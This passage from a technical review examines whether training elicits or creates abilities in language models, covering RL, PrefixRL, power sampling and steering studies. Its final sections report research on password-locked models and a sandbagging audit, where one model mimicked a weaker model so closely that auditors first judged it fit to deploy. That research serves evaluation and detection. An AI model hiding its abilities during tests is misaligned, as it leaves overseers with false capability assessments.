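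In the 20-digit task, this would mean starting after 8 to 16 digits. A learner that treated each position separately would master the last 12 digits and learn nothing about the first 8. It would guess those 8 correctly once in 256 attempts, so its success rate on the full task would rise from about one in a million to one in 256, which is high enough that ordinary RL could make progress.

Setlur and colleagues call this kind of explanation *stitching*, in which the model gets better at finishing solutions from points it sometimes reaches by itself. But they found that practice on prefixed problems also changes how the model begins its solutions, although it never trained on those beginnings. This can happen in a neural network because the same weights produce every part of a solution. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this back-generalization.

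### How much information a rare success supplies

When the stored solutions come from rejection sampling, the distance from the base model can be very small. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability a. Keeping only its correct attempts gives a new distribution:

μ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / a if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

Every correct solution becomes 1/a times as likely as before, so

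KL(μ‖π₀) = Σ μ(y | x) × log( μ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = log(1/a)

For a problem that the model solves once in 5,000 attempts, this is log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. If success were a thousand times rarer, the figure would rise by only about ten bits.

To see what these bits do, suppose two developers have the same model and the same stream of random numbers. One can give the other a correct solution by sending only the number of the attempt that produced it. That takes about 14 bits on average, and the model supplies everything else.

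The logarithm applies to the total probability of all correct solutions, whereas PrefixRL stores only one solution per problem. The model μ in the formal assumption assigns probability 1 to that exact text, so its distance from the base model is −log π₀(y | x), which depends only on how probable that one text is. If a trace has 10,000 tokens and each adds half a bit on average, the distance is 5,000 bits. Setlur and colleagues use the smaller figure, based on all correct solutions, when they discuss their bound, but strictly it belongs to a different μ. In the 20-digit task, both figures are 20 bits because only one sequence is correct.

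The gap between 12.3 and 5,000 bits also helps explain why SFT on a rare solution can do harm, since most of the text has little to do with why the solution is correct.

If each of the 1,000 problems had a success rate of one in 5,000, selecting the solutions would supply about 12,300 bits of information, or 1.5 kilobytes. RL supplies more, because the verifier checks new attempts throughout training. With 400 updates, 128 problems per update and eight attempts per problem, it produces about 410,000 results. Each result carries at most one bit, so the total is at most 51 kilobytes.

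This amount of information is tiny compared with what a model can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter, which would give an 8-billion-parameter model room for about 4 gigabytes. The amount is closer to the information needed to adapt a pretrained model to a task, which Vergara-Browne, Pimentel and Mosbach (2026) found was often just a few kilobytes.

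Competition mathematics draws on far more than 50 kilobytes of knowledge and technique, so the Llama model almost certainly had most of what it needed before PrefixRL began. But something new can take only a few bits. The 20-digit sequence is only 20 bits long, yet a learner can't do the task without it, and a missing mathematical idea might be nearly as short.

### Elicitation as change within a model's reach

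Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test based on *accessible support*, the set of behaviours a model can produce within limited budgets for things like sampling and search. Under this test, training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour already in the set more reliable, and creates one if it changes the set.

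They argue that whether a developer uses SFT or RL doesn't settle the matter. SFT can pass on methods that the model would never have found, while RL may only strengthen what it already does. Many forms of RL include a penalty for moving away from the base model p₀. If R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z

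where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula only reweights the base model's outputs, but the effect can be dramatic. Take a problem with a success rate of one in 5,000 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With β at 0.2, the success rate rises to 2.9 percent. With β at 0.1, it rises to 82 percent. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the distribution of correct attempts from the previous calculation.

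So a sudden jump in scores needn't mean the model gained a new ability. But the formula describes the best model, and ordinary RL may never reach that model if its attempts rarely succeed. The formula also fits PrefixRL only loosely, because Setlur and colleagues did not use the penalty it assumes.

Li and Liu describe four regimes, which run from clear elicitation to clear creation.

| Regime | Base model before training | What training has to do |
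|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Shows the behaviour readily | Make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Shows it rarely, but often enough to appear in a large sample | Select the successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Can't reliably get through a series of unlikely steps | Change how attempts arise, for example through search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
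| Unsupported | Doesn't show it at all | Bring in new information, or use a different model or way of learning |

A problem that is out of reach can come within reach if the tester allows more attempts, even though the model hasn't changed. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in 5,000, a tester has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a correct solution in 512 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 20,000.

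Another reason PrefixRL is hard to classify is that the regimes depend on both how rare a behaviour was and what training did about it, and here the two suggest different regimes. The base model could produce complete correct solutions given enough attempts, which suggests tail reweighting. But the method starts attempts partway through a solution, which changes how solutions arise, as in barrier-crossing discovery.

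There is some evidence that reach before training predicts what a model will learn. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on the identifier codes for terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. After fine-tuning on other terms, the model gave the right code for 5.8 percent of 379 terms it had initially got wrong. Most of the improvement came from about 40 terms whose codes the model had produced at least once when sampled at high temperature before fine-tuning, and improvement on the rest was negligible. The pattern may differ for reasoning problems, since a model can work out a solution but not an arbitrary code.

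### Counting what a model learns from its training data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning instead of how often it succeeded beforehand. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. The researchers record the cost of each training answer just before the model first trains on it, and add up the costs:

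MDL = Σ −log₂ p(answer i | question i, training on the first i − 1 examples)

The *excess description length*, or EDL, is then

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the average cost of an answer to a new question after training.

They explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Alice has the questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends each answer encoded using the model's current predictions, then both train their models on that answer in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. MDL is the total length of her messages, and EDL is the part of that length that went into improving the model's predictions.

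Suppose a model trains on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. It starts by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bits. EDL is 19 bits if the loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, and about 950 bits if it falls steadily over all 1,000. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference.

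Donoway and colleagues use five simplified models of learning to show how EDL behaves. When the answers are random, EDL averages zero even if the model memorises them, because nothing it learns helps with new questions. By contrast, one example can reveal a whole rule. If 1,023 of 1,024 possible rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", only one rule remains. A single example might bring out an ability in the same way, if the model only needs to learn which of its existing skills to use.

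If a task consists of 100 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Each new example becomes more useful as the learner approaches full coverage, and less useful afterwards. When training creates an ability, which the researchers call *teaching*, EDL per example can therefore rise as the dataset grows, whereas with elicitation it falls from the start.

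The other two simplified models show how EDL can mislead. A language model usually learns the answer format quickly, which can look like elicitation, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself. A rule that saves one bit on 1 percent of questions improves the average by only about 0.01 bits per example, so EDL could be low even when the model has gained a new ability that applies only to rare, difficult problems.

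Donoway and colleagues report that the two patterns appeared as predicted in arithmetic and reasoning tasks in companion experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the model needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

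They also trained small sets of weights instead of the whole model. For elicitation, performance began to fall when the model had to store more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter, while for teaching the limit was above 1 bit per parameter. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance when it already has the ability.

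An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold only 3,200 bits, so most of what the model used must have come from pretraining. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

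### The same problem with two different traces

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, and a developer trains it on a correct trace. The trace might be one of the model's own rare successes, or a stronger model might have written it.

The model's own trace shows that it could reach a solution, at least given several thousand attempts. If training makes that solution common, the training counts as elicitation on a budget of 20,000 attempts, though a tester limited to 512 would probably say it created a new ability.

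When the training trace comes from the stronger model, the student could still solve the problem once in 5,000 attempts before training. If it later solves the problem by a route it already used occasionally, training has only made that route more common. But if it uses the teacher's method, which it might have found by itself only once in a trillion attempts, the method is new to the model even though the correct answer isn't. Accessible support is therefore a clear test only once the tester has decided whether the behaviour in question is getting the answer or using the method.

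In practice, a developer may have only the teacher's trace and a few hundred failed attempts by the student. The developer can't tell from these whether the student's success rate was one in 5,000 or one in a trillion.

EDL depends on how many more bits the base model needs to encode the traces than necessary. For a model's own correct traces, this excess averages log(1/a), or 12.3 bits per trace at a success rate of one in 5,000. EDL can't exceed that average, provided that training steadily improves the model's predictions. The excess could be far larger for a stronger model's traces. If each of 10,000 tokens took 0.1 bits more than necessary, the excess would start at 1,000 bits per trace.

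Much of that excess might come from the teacher's writing style, which the student would learn quickly. A gain per trace that kept rising after the student had learned the style would be better evidence of teaching. By that standard, the early levelling-off in Cai and colleagues' experiments looks more like elicitation, though they didn't measure EDL.

The two approaches can also give conflicting results. With a budget of 512 attempts, the 20-digit sequence is out of a random guesser's reach, so learning it counts as creation. But the learner takes in only 20 bits, which would be a very small EDL for most tasks.

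Donoway and colleagues developed EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, so applying it to PrefixRL would take further work. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* notes that it is still an open question whether RL adds information or mainly reweights what a model can already produce, and that earlier work had not measured this in bits.

### Who chooses the budget

If a language model has an ability whenever it gives a correct answer some probability, then training can hardly ever create an ability, because a model gives almost every text some probability. Under that definition, a random typist can prove every theorem that has a written proof, because the typist has some chance of typing the proof.

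Li and Liu accept this point, so they define reach by what a model can do on a finite budget. They say the boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the way of judging success and the available computation. They think researchers should therefore explain how training produced a gain instead of only reporting it. They describe the unsupported regime as having zero probability, but treat it as a limiting case that new data or a different model might change.

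Their mathematics does not supply a cut-off. As the success rate a falls from one in 5,000 to one in a trillion, log₂(1/a) rises smoothly from 12.3 bits to about 40. Their budgets cover optimisation as well as sampling. If the optimisation budget included the training run under study, everything the run achieved would count as already within reach. A tester therefore has to leave that run out and set the budget before seeing the results.

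Li and Liu also consider the objection that RL can discover strategies nobody demonstrated. They agree that RL can help create abilities, but they credit the search, tools or interaction that produce new attempts for the reward to select.

EDL doesn't need a sampling budget, but it depends on the training algorithm. A lower learning rate can make a model improve more slowly and so raise its EDL, even though its initial ability is the same. Donoway and colleagues reply that training methods do differ in how efficiently they extract information, and that comparisons should keep the method fixed.

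A budget can still reflect a practical limit. If each attempt costs one cent, finding a solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts costs about $50. Finding one that appears once in a trillion attempts costs about $10 billion. Most people would call only the cheaper solution within reach, even though no sharp line separates the two.

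## Drawing out ability without training, and looking inside trained models

Researchers can also test whether training added an ability by leaving the base model's weights alone and changing only how they sample its text, or a few of the numbers it computes while producing that text. If the base model then does as well as the trained model, most of the ability must have been in the weights already. The argument fails if the change itself supplies help with the problems, so it matters where the change came from.

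The simplest change is to put worked examples in the prompt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model solved 39.6 percent of GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from the question alone and 74.8 percent after reading a few examples. RL raised the score to 76.0 percent, so the examples helped nearly as much as training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the examples raised the score only from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent after RL. The examples may partly explain the smaller gain, because adding them to the RL-trained model's prompt lowered its score to 45.0 percent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes that examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems.

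### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RL mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours, as Yue and colleagues argued, a suitable sampling method should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to draw each trace y for a problem x from

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z

where p is the base model's distribution and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They mostly use α = 4, so a trace that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method, which they call power sampling, uses no verifier, training data or second model.

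Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model can produce three solutions: one that begins with opening A and has probability 0.4, and two that begin with opening B and have probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60 percent of the time. A low temperature with the same exponent raises this to about 84 percent, because B is the more likely first step. Power sampling picks A 61 percent of the time, because A leads to the most probable solution.

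Computing Z would mean adding up every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then chooses a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts the new version with probability

min( 1, [ p(new)^α × q(old | new) ] / [ p(old)^α × q(new | old) ] )

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block.

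If solutions average T tokens and each block of B tokens gets N steps, power sampling generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500 the multiplier is 8.84, which Karan and Du compare to the amount of sampling in one pass of RL over a dataset of the same size. But a developer runs RL training once, while power sampling needs extra tokens for every new problem. The multiplier also grows with solution length, so with the same settings, a 6,500-token solution would take about 85 times the usual number of tokens.

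The table gives single-attempt accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Its RL training used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

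On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87 percent of the gain from RL, but a low temperature alone recovered 67 percent. Much of what RL seemed to add was therefore available by sampling the base model less randomly. Power sampling's largest lead over RL was 60 points on HumanEval, with a Phi model that GRPO had made worse at programming.

Power sampling also kept the attempts varied. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the RL-trained model's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

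The results are much weaker on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 on newer Qwen models. For a 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, only 18 percent of the gain from RL. The model solved 400 of the 500 problems in at least one of eight runs with power sampling, and 408 with ordinary sampling. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent improvement, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

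This is expected, because power sampling favours solutions the base model gives high probability, whether or not they are correct. If a wrong solution is twice as probable as the correct one, setting α to 4 makes it 16 times as probable. On a problem that a model has failed 512 times, the correct solution is unlikely to be among the model's most probable texts, and the sampler has no reward signal to guide it there. Success with power sampling can therefore show that the model already had an ability, but failure on a hard problem is weak evidence that it didn't.

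### Steering a base model towards a trained one

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the text as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can change what the model writes next by adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the activations at one layer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses steering vectors to test whether a base model already has the reasoning behaviours of its trained version.

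They identify those behaviours with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds activations by combining a few of them. They train it on the trained model's activations, averaged over each sentence of reasoning, and allow it only 5 to 15 directions. A language model then labels each direction from example sentences, with names such as "Applying Known Formulas".

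For each behaviour, the researchers train a vector that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token at points where the two disagree. A small additional network sets the strength of the push. When the base model solves a new problem, the trained model runs alongside it. If they agree on the next token, it is added to the text. Otherwise, the autoencoder is used to select a behaviour from the trained model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model as it writes the token.

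The table shows some of the results on MATH-500. "Gap recovered" is the steered model's gain divided by the trained model's gain.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Steered | Trained | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
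| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |

Across three test sets, steering recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the four RL-trained models and changed roughly 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for the four distilled models, but their published results average about 8.5 percent over all three sets. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

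The average for RL somewhat overstates how well steering works, because recovery was highest for the smallest models, which had improved least. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, steering recovered between 49 and 60 percent of the gap on the two sets of competition problems. The rest of the gap could be new ability, or something that a few vectors can't express.

Control experiments show that the gains from steering depend on both the choice of behaviours and the vectors used. On two of the RL-trained models, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing behaviours at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

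Steering could carry enough information to supply the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it uses too few vectors, too rarely, to do so. With 15 behaviours and 12 percent of tokens steered, the choice of behaviours and positions over a 1,000-token solution can carry up to about 1,000 bits. Picking out a correct solution that the base model writes once in 5,000 attempts takes only about 12 bits. The trained model makes these choices while working on the same problem, so it could be guiding the base model towards the answer.

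Steering affected more tokens in the distilled models but recovered much less, which counts against this explanation. It doesn't prove that distillation taught new behaviours, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding vectors may work less well for distilled models.

### Formatting changes first

Du and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, taken before RL and at regular points during 600 steps of GRPO. Because the autoencoder used the same directions, or *features*, at every checkpoint, they could see which ones grew stronger or weaker.

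The changes were small and gradual, and were largest near the output. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks that set off formulas. Those that shrank responded more to the objects and units in a problem.

Du and colleagues graded each response in two ways to separate formatting from mathematics. The strict grade required a correct answer inside the expected markers, as the training reward did. The lenient grade accepted a correct answer even without the markers. They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations as a steering vector.

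| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the answer markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL more than tripled the score under strict grading but added only 3.3 points under lenient grading, well within the margin of error. The model had mostly learned to mark where its answer was. Du and colleagues say that steering recovers about 80 percent of the gain from RL, but in these results the steered model scored higher than the RL-trained one on every measure. Either way, RL had produced little improvement in reasoning for steering to reproduce.

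Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the base model in that test. The model marked its answer 98.3 percent of the time, up from 10.8 percent. The formatting features changed early, with about 86 percent of all the strengthening complete within 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Some of the gain in the lenient score may still come from formatting, because the lenient grader uses the last number when an answer has no markers.

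Du and colleagues also checked whether RL had enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once.

However, the base model already solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single attempts, and it solved 78 percent of them within eight attempts. The result therefore can't be extended to problems that a model fails hundreds of times.

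The study also found features that matter for arithmetic. Removing a small set of them from an RL-trained model cut its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model raised its score by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Steering with a fixed vector may be unable to reproduce that pattern, so its failure doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability.

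The autoencoder also leaves slightly more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could lie in that unexplained variation. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features, but they report no results from it.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues look in the generated text itself for the decisions that account for RL's gain. They trained a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

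They then ran the base and RL-trained models on the same growing text and compared each model's most probable token at each step. If the two tokens differed, they added the RL-trained model's token to the text. Otherwise, they sampled the next token from the base model. The RL-trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from RL (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 109 percent).

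| Model or change | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Must begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The RL-trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Having the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually does, recovered 35 percent of the gain from RL training. That word contains no information about any particular problem, so the base model almost certainly already had the ability needed for this part of the gain. Most of the rest depended on the RL-trained model's later choices.

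One problem asks for the number of pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. The base model failed all 16 attempts, giving various wrong answers. It could find the two families of solutions, but it never checked whether they overlapped. In a successful combined attempt, the families' counts of 51 and 67 pairs were first added to get 118. The base model would then have begun a new section, but the RL-trained model supplied the word "Wait". The base model went on to write most of a check that found one pair in both families, and the attempt ended with the correct answer, 117.

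The benefit depends on using reflective words such as "Wait" at the right moment. Pass@1 fell by more than half under a rule that inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section after a formula. In 38 successful combined attempts on problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than reflective words.

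Using only the base model's uncertainty, a program could predict where the base and RL-trained models' probabilities would differ most. But resampling or inserting fixed words at those points did not help. The base model lacked a good choice of what to write there. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering works much less well when it applies the wrong behaviour.

With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL-trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is possible to keep RL's useful choices without its full loss of variety. They also say that their results do not establish that RL creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

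The results also don't show that the ability was already there. A chess novice who could borrow a grandmaster's move at every critical point would play far better without already having the skill. The successful attempts contained about 240 borrowed tokens on average. At each of those points the base model gave a different token a higher probability, so the borrowed one had a probability of at most one half. The chance that the base model would produce the same 240 tokens unaided is therefore at most 1 in 2^240. Most of those tokens probably didn't matter, and the base model could reach the answer in other ways. But the borrowed tokens carry at least 240 bits of information, which could easily include something that RL had added.

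### Problems with no observed success

None of these four studies examines a model trained on problems it had failed hundreds of times. The closest case is a group of 19 AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues' base model failed in all 16 attempts but the combination solved at least once. In the main run, the base model solved 36 of the 120 problems within 16 attempts. In a separate run, it solved about 74 within 256 attempts, so it could probably have solved many of the 19 with more attempts.

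A method also looks better than it is when judged on problems chosen because it solved them. On eight such problems, which the base and RL-trained models had each failed 16 times, the combination succeeded in 9.4 percent of its first 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts per problem, its success rate was 3.6 percent.

The closest evidence on problems that a model has failed hundreds of times is still the measurement by Setlur and colleagues. Their Llama model began to succeed once the opening of a solution gave it the key idea.

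The same Llama model would suit a stricter steering test, because it had written one correct solution to each of its 1,000 hard problems before PrefixRL began. A researcher could derive steering vectors from the solutions to half of those problems and try them on the other half. Neither the vectors nor the decisions about when to apply them would then come from a model that had already had the training. If the base model began to solve the remaining problems regularly, that would be much stronger evidence that it had the ability before PrefixRL.

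## Tests on models whose abilities are known in advance

The results so far are open to dispute because nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model could do before a training run. Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling which abilities a model has. They teach a model an ability and then train it to hide that ability, or they choose its pretraining data. When later training raises the model's score, they can check whether it already had the ability.

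### Hiding an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80 percent of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so the model could not treat just any extra text as the password.

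For programming, a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters produced the strong answers, and a Pythia model with 1 billion produced the weak ones. The locked model had the same DeepSeek base as the strong one. The researchers entered the password to see what the locked model could do, then trained it without the password and measured how much of that performance came back.

On programming and competition mathematics, a single correct solution written by GPT-4 was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, if the model trained on it many times. Using 512 solutions was little better than four. Restoring performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a full solution is more informative and harder to memorise than the letter of an answer.

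The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training the locked model on solutions from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model raised it above that Llama's own level but not to its full hidden ability, however many solutions the researchers used. On a task about explaining errors in code, training on reference explanations also left the model well below its hidden ability, while training on explanations from the strong model brought it up to that level. So when training on demonstrations fails to raise a score, the model may have the ability but be unable to imitate those particular demonstrations.

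Training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, also restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on examples from one subject restored performance on the other. Using a different password for each subject did not prevent this kind of transfer. Demonstrations in one subject can hardly teach another, so the training must have weakened something the locks had in common.

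As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few of the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already wrote. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery therefore came from the training itself weakening the lock, although good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

A lock added by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove. To test this, the researchers trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Some models learned all the functions before being fine-tuned to have the lock, while others were trained with it from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

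### When only a checker is available

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock models by rewarding correct answers, without using good demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. In another, they trained it to prefer the better of two answers to the same problem.

Both methods could restore most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors if the model was already right often enough without the password. They did much worse on mathematics when the model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, which almost never solved those problems. Training first on a few mediocre solutions often helped.

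In the most extreme case, the locked model wrote random tokens unless it saw the password. RL failed on this model, although the ability was certainly in the weights, since putting the password in the prompt would bring it out. A failed RL run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### An audit for deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the result of a contest to see whether auditors could detect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, organised the contest with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

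One team prepared five models, two of which had password locks. A second team, the auditors, had to identify the locked ones without knowing how any of the five had been made. The auditors could compare each model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that they knew to be harmless. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging, before and after they could train it.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
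|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitated the 8-billion one on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | The same Llama, underperforming only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The 8-billion Llama with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

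In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours, mostly reading transcripts and trying prompts. They judged only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit to deploy. Cedar's makers had trained it to match the smaller Llama's full probability distribution for each next token, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompts meant to bring out more ability often helped the harmless models at least as much.

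In the second phase, the auditors took a task that a model had struggled with and trained it repeatedly on a single correct transcript of that task from a Claude model. They kept the version that scored best on the evaluation. Cedar scored higher than it had with its password on every evaluation where they tried this, which revealed its hidden ability. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, but in a later test the training raised its score by about 35 points.

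Indenting the descriptions of software tools by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked Oak, but this password raised its score by only 13 points. The other 22 or so points of the 35-point gain can't have come from removing the lock. The transcript may have taught the model something about these challenges, or brought out ability that the original Llama also failed to show. An auditor without the password would see only the 35-point gain and greatly overestimate how much ability Oak was hiding.

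Models that were hiding nothing improved as well. A single transcript raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions and the reference Llama's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points each. Keeping the best of many trained versions also inflates such gains, because some versions score well by chance. Most models could reach nearly 100 percent at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they only had to copy the moves.

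A rise in performance after training is therefore an unreliable sign that a model was hiding its ability, although the same training was very good at stopping models from hiding it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to make a sandbagging model perform well than to prove that it was sandbagging.

The audit also limits what can be concluded from Greenblatt and colleagues' results on transfer. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak had only one kind of hidden ability, and training it on other tasks did not improve that ability. In one case, training on an example raised Oak's score by 7 points on the example's own task but did not raise its score on the hacking challenges. An auditor who has no correct demonstrations for the task in question could therefore miss an ability that is hidden only on that kind of task.

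Other methods gave mixed results. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had unlocked some models by training them to stop refusing harmful requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this, it lowered most scores, and they point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A detector trained to recognise deception in the models' internal activations responded strongly to Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered it. Adding random noise to the weights improved the best score by an average of 9 percent on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4 percent on tasks where they weren't, too small a difference to rely on.

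### Controlling what pretraining contained

When researchers lock an ability, they know the model has it. They can also do the opposite and keep certain problems out of pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models only on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was written as a story, for example about animals in a zoo, and took between 2 and 10 operations to solve. A program checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

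The researchers then ran RL on problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 attempts. The gains, of up to 42 points, appeared on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Practice on much easier or much harder problems did not work as well.

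Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that RL adds more when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are just beyond what the model does reliably. This helps explain the earlier disagreement over pass@k, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested RL on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

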